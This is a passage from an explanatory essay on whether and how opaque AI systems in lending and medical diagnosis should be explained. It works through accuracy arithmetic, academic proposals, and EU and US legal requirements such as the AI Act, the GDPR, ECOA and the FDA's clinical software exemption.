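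Da Silva imagines a tool that has outperformed the average healthcare provider for years, in many settings and with diverse patients. An explanation method then gives an odd account of which inputs matter. Da Silva would investigate but keep using the tool. This is reasonable, since the explanation could be wrong and withdrawing the tool would harm patients.

The argument depends on thorough outside review, and Da Silva defends the use of opaque tools mainly where the risks are fairly low. The argument is also easier to accept in medicine than in lending, because a doctor can usually explain why a patient needs an operation using evidence that doesn't come from the AI system, while a loan applicant has only the lender's letter to explain the decision.

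Buijsman considers what organisations could publish about a system as a whole, including its aims, accuracy, biases and arrangements for human oversight and appeals. This information would let the applicant object to the lender's use of the system, and might even let her plan her next application. But he points out that it wouldn't help her challenge the reasoning behind her own refusal, and a system that is acceptable overall can still make a mistake about her.

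### When appeals expose errors

Defenders of the swamping argument can accept that explanations have all these benefits. Reasons would help the correctly refused applicant plan, complain and feel taken seriously, but if the lender refuses the same people with and without explanations, its decisions are equally accurate. The arguments from self-advocacy and legitimacy are therefore objections to the premises that a correct decision is the only aim and that explanations are valuable only as a means to it. They are not evidence that explanations make the loan officer right more often.

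Appeals can be an exception. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans and 2,000 of them would default. A system that is right about 95% of each group refuses 1,900 of the people who would default and 400 who would repay. About one in six refusals is therefore wrong. The lender may never discover these mistakes, because it doesn't see whether the people it refused would have repaid.

If explanations helped 100 of those 400 people find errors and win an appeal, errors would fall from 500 to 400 and accuracy would rise from 95% to 96%. If they also helped 50 people win appeals for loans they would default on, accuracy would rise only to 95.5%. More than 100 such mistakes would lower accuracy below 95%. The improvement comes after the original decision, so an experiment that measured only the loan officer's first choice would miss it. Lenders could get some of the same benefit by showing applicants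 the data about them, without explaining the output.

Buijsman suggests changing the AI system's role so that a person can explain every decision that someone might want to contest. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough. An employee evaluates all other claims without AI assistance. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore ask a person who knows the reasons, even though the system is opaque.

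A lender could do the same with the 2,300 applications its system would have refused. Every rejected applicant could then get an explanation from the person who made the decision. If staff were right about 80% of the applicants who would repay and 80% of those who would default, they would approve 320 of the 400 who would repay, but also 380 of the 1,900 who would default. Wrongful refusals would fall from 400 to 80, but bad loans would rise from 100 to 480, and overall accuracy would fall from 95% to 94.4%.

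## Legal requirements to explain AI outputs

Some laws require lenders to give rejected loan applicants reasons for the decision. Other laws require AI companies to help doctors and loan officers understand the systems they use. The table summarises six such rules in the European Union and the United States.

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The system's developer, to the organisation using it | The system's accuracy and limits, and how to interpret its outputs | Better decisions |
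| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The developer, to the people overseeing the system | How to monitor, interpret and override it | Oversight |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system, to the decision subject | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Contestation |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation processing the data, to the decision subject | How it used her data to reach an automated decision | Contestation |
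| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender, to the applicant | The main reasons for refusing credit | Contestation and preventing discrimination |
| US exemption for clinical software | The developer, to the health professional | The basis of the software's recommendations | Better decisions |

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes systems for assessing creditworthiness and most systems for diagnosing disease. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it, such as a bank or a clinic, the "deployer".

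Under *Article 13* in the European Commission's current text, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. Their instructions must state the system's expected accuracy, the metric used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. For example, if a melanoma classifier is likely to be less accurate with a different camera, the provider must warn clinics.

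The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable", so a provider could probably comply with a system that shows only "melanoma" or "nevus", as long as doctors had enough information to use those labels properly. In practice, Article 13 may require a well-documented accuracy figure more often than a heat map. Defenders of opaque systems recommend something similar.

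*Article 14*, also in the European Commission's current text, requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its outputs correctly and override them. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that oversight is especially important for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy.

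A doctor who knows about automation bias can still follow a wrong output. If a provider supplies an override button, a page about automation bias and a guide to the heat maps, an inspector could tick off most of Article 14 without finding out whether doctors catch any errors. But the article also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of this from actual use.

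Articles 13 and 14 are mainly for users and the organisations they work for. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's current text, gives the decision subject a right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be wrong, so a loan applicant who was correctly refused can ask too.

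The dermatologist's patient probably can't demand an explanation under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. The article covers most of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as lending, hiring and education, but the list doesn't include diagnosing disease. Diagnostic systems are usually high-risk because EU law regulates them as medical devices. To find out why her doctor recommended an operation, the patient would have to rely on medical law, such as the rules on informed consent.

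It is also not entirely clear how much Article 86 requires a lender to explain. If a loan officer weighed a risk score together with an applicant's debts and income, he could describe those considerations without knowing what produced the score. If he simply followed the score, he probably could not explain the main elements of the decision without saying what went into the score. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to a business manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

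### When the AI Act's rules apply

Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for credit-scoring systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For diagnostic systems that are high-risk as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The EU attributed the postponements to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

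The requirements for medical AI may also become less strict before they take effect. The same regulation allows the European Commission to limit these requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where existing product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers.

Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, has a different starting date. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a consolidated text of the Act's provisions on timing, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't include Article 86 among the postponed parts. The right therefore formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit-scoring systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then. A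 rejected applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses in the annex, and that legislators could have explicitly postponed the right if they had wanted to.

The lender has a further argument if its system is already on the market. Under the amended Act, the rules apply to operators of existing high-risk systems only if the systems' design changes significantly after the new starting date. Read literally, this could exempt a bank from Article 86 for as long as it used an unchanged system. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change.

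Enforcement may be slow too. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) reports that several member states had not yet appointed the national authorities that will supervise certain AI systems.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 15 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An organisation normally has a month to reply to a request, but until 2025 it was unclear how much it had to tell the person asking.

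The case that clarified this began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't given the customer meaningful information about the assessment. Another court had to decide what the company should do about it, and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance.

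In its summary *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union says that a company using automated credit assessment must enable the customer to understand which personal data it used and how. A counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result, may be a suitable way to do this. Merely handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. The explanation is meant to let the customer understand and challenge the decision.

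The ruling also requires explanations to be faithful. In the passage quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". A lender that refused someone because of her postcode couldn't satisfy this by pointing out that her debts would also have justified a refusal. The right is to an account of how the decision was actually made, whereas Babic and colleagues think organisations owe people good justifications for their decisions. Explanations from a simpler model that imitates the original may not meet the requirement, since the simpler model's principles aren't necessarily the ones the lender applied.

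Companies may worry about giving away trade secrets. As Martens and colleagues point out, telling a rejected applicant what income would have got her the loan also reveals the bank's threshold. The Court ruled that companies can't decide for themselves to withhold such information. They have to give it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't impose a general rule denying customers access to trade secrets.

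The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to decisions that organisations make solely by automated means. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If a loan officer relies mainly on their own judgement and gives the score little weight, the decision still falls outside the rule, and the applicant may therefore have a weaker right to an explanation.

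Article 86 of the AI Act helps fill this gap because it also covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects its practical impact to be limited because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. That seems right for fully automated refusals, where existing EU rights take precedence over Article 86. Article 86 could add more in the common case where a person makes the final decision using an AI system's score.

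### Four reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give its specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. These rules come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending that Congress amended in 1976, and from Regulation B, which implements it.

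According to a Senate committee report on the 1976 amendments, the requirement to give reasons was meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants learn what is wrong with their credit and correct mistakes. Neither purpose depends on improving the loan officer's judgement at the time of the decision.

The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, even if the applicant won't see how they relate to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The GDPR ruling seems to require more, because the customer in that case has to understand how the company used her data.

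Choosing the main reasons can be hard, even in a simple system that gives points for each factor. The commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed or among all applicants, and it accepts other methods too. Suppose she scored as follows.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among people who just passed | Average among all applicants |
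|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 | 28 |
| Recent missed payments | 25 | 30 | 45 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost the most points on her credit history (20) and her debts (15). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on her debts (25) and missed payments (20). A lender that gave two reasons could truthfully list either pair in its letter to her. If she had never missed a payment, only the letter citing missed payments would alert her to the mistake in her file.

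A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender needs another way to find the main reasons for its decision, such as SHAP, a popular feature attribution method. Martens and colleagues warn that running an approximate version of SHAP twice on the same application can produce two different sets of important features. The reasons in the applicant's letter could then depend partly on chance. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. The duty itself comes from the Act and Regulation B.

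### Software that a doctor can check for herself

Another US rule depends much more directly on the claim that explanations improve users' decisions. Software for diagnosing or treating patients often counts as a medical device, and its developer may need to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when treating a patient.

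The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images or signals from certain diagnostic equipment. The dermatologist's system analyses images, so it is a medical device however good its explanations are. The exemption mostly covers software that works with information a doctor could read for herself, such as test results, diagnoses and treatment guidelines.

Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug and shows the patient's kidney test next to the relevant table from a published guideline. The doctor can check both in less than a minute, and Fok and Weld expect this kind of quick check to improve decisions. She could check much less if a program used 200 items in each patient's records to predict who would deteriorate, and listed only the five most influential.

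In guidance issued in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the software uses, how its algorithm works and how they tested it. It also recommends that they tell the doctor about relevant gaps in the patient's data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because a doctor would have no time to review the basis for its recommendations.

The new guidance also relaxes the FDA's position on software that recommends only one option. Under the 2022 guidance, such software generally failed to qualify. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the rules for medical devices when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to add bad alternatives just to fill out a list. But a doctor who sees a single recommendation may think less about other options.

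The exemption in effect lets a developer replace the FDA's review of the software with the doctor's review of each recommendation. Suppose 10% of a program's recommendations are wrong. If doctors catch nine errors in ten, 1% of all recommendations lead to a wrong decision. If the explanations are persuasive and doctors catch only two errors in ten, 8% do. To qualify, a developer must enable doctors to check the recommendations but doesn't have to measure how many errors they catch.

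This is a serious weakness, because explanations have improved decisions little on average in experiments. It would be more serious if the exemption were broad enough to cover programs that analyze X-rays or skin lesions. Doctors also use textbooks and guidelines that the FDA hasn't reviewed, and it would be odd to regulate a program heavily for looking up the same table. The exemption is easiest to defend when the doctor can check the recommendation itself, not just read how the algorithm works.

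### Requiring an explanation for every output

Lawmakers could require developers to provide an explanation with every output of a high-risk system. The case for this is strongest for decisions that people may want to contest, because nobody knows in advance which applicant will find a mistake in her file. Explanations might also keep users alert, since Spatola found that people who had relied on direct answers were worse at noticing when a system began to fail.

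The main drawback of requiring explanations is that they can persuade users to accept wrong outputs. They also take time to read. An inspector can easily see whether a screen contains an explanation, but needs an experiment to find out whether it is faithful. Developers could therefore satisfy the law with text that merely sounds reasonable. Martens and colleagues worry that explanations can create an illusion of accountability in this way.

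This approach assumes that users read explanations and can tell good reasons from bad ones. The factory workers with heat maps seem to have done this, but the clinicians with the biased pneumonia model mostly didn't.

### Requiring proof of accuracy and monitoring

A law could instead require developers to prove that a system is accurate and deployers to keep checking that it is. This works best where the right answer eventually becomes known and the system is much better than its users. A clinic would spend its money testing the system with its own patients rather than on explanations that might not help its doctors.

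Monitoring is slow to detect problems that affect only a few patients. With a conventional statistical test, a clinic would need to check about 150 lesions with confirmed diagnoses to have an 80% chance of noticing that a system's accuracy had fallen from 95% to 90%. That is manageable for the system as a whole. But if accuracy fell only for lesions on palms and soles, and these made up 2% of the total, the clinic would have to collect confirmed diagnoses for about 7,500 lesions to get 150 of that kind. It would need fewer if it deliberately tested small groups, but it would have to know which groups to test.

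Lenders have a harder problem, since they don't see whether the people they refuse would have repaid. The lender that refused 2,300 applicants could find out by approving a random 5% of them, but about 95 of those 115 extra loans would end in default. Explanations might reveal some mistakes more cheaply, if applicants recognised false information about themselves.

The approach assumes that users will follow correct outputs without knowing the reasons for them and will still notice obvious errors. A regulator can test the first assumption by measuring the accuracy of final decisions as well as that of the system. It could then require training or a different display if doctors were rejecting too many correct outputs.

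### Testing whether explanations work in actual use

The law could instead give developers credit for explanations only if they showed that the explanations improved decisions in practice. Deployers would randomly assign users to see the AI's outputs with or without explanations, then compare their decisions. Regulators would learn whether the explanations had helped users or merely persuaded them. This would work best for widely used systems, because many clinics or banks could share the cost of a single trial.

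Good trials would often need to be large. If doctors are right 94% of the time with the output alone and 95% of the time with an explanation as well, a trial would need about 8,200 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One doctor in each group, assessing 2,000 lesions a year, would take about four years to make that many, and the trial would need more decisions if some doctors are consistently better than others. The researchers would also need to check some lesions that nobody would normally biopsy, or they would not count the melanomas that doctors missed.

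The developer might release a new version before the trial ends. A regulator could therefore require a full trial for the first version and smaller checks after each update. It could also ask for a cheaper test before the trial, for example of whether users can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones in old cases with known answers. The AI Act's requirement that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems might provide a legal basis for such tests.

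Applying a trial's results to the workplace means assuming that users will behave there as they did in the trial. Doctors may read explanations carefully while researchers are watching and skip them six months later. A negative result would also apply only to the purpose the trial tested. If explanations didn't improve loan officers' decisions, the bank could remove the explanations from the officers' screens, but it would still have to give applicants reasons.

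### Requiring an explainable decision

Buijsman proposes that the final decision should be explainable, even if the AI system isn't. He thinks this gives organisations a strong reason, though not an absolute duty, to avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision, such as one that outputs "melanoma" for a doctor to accept or reject. A doctor who accepts that output may have no other reason to give for the diagnosis, and both overreliance and underreliance are hard to avoid.

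One of his examples is a system that helps doctors diagnose sepsis. It suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the doctor's uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it by citing them, without mentioning the AI. But the system can still do harm if it fails to suggest the test that would have revealed the infection and the doctor doesn't think of it. That omission may be as hard to explain as a wrong diagnosis.

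In another example, Swedish researchers tested AI in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally examine each scan. In the version Buijsman describes, one radiologist and an AI system independently examined each scan, and a woman went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. Screening became more efficient and detected more cancers. The radiologist couldn't rely too much on the system, because its output didn't influence her assessment.

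As a simplified example, suppose the radiologist and the system each find 80% of cancers, and a woman is called back if either flags her. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cancers. If the system misses half of the cancers that the radiologist misses, together they miss 10%. Using both also causes more false alarms. If each flags 5% of healthy women and these errors are unrelated, 9.75% of healthy women will be called back, some of them only because of an output that nobody can explain. Follow-up tests provide reasons for the final diagnosis, but not for the unexplained callbacks, which can cause weeks of worry.

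Article 86 of the AI Act already partly resembles Buijsman's proposal, since it requires deployers to explain the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in it. His proposal goes further by giving organisations a reason to change that role. Changing it can be expensive if the system makes much better decisions than people, as with the lender whose staff reconsidered every refusal and made many more bad loans.

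His proposal assumes that people can make the remaining decisions well and that the reasons they give are their real ones. A doctor could follow an AI system's diagnosis and then write a convincing justification based on the patient's symptoms, so her decision would look explainable even though the system's output had determined it. Clinics could make this harder by asking doctors to record their own diagnosis and reasons before they see the output. They would also have to make sure that doctors got enough practice to diagnose patients without the system.
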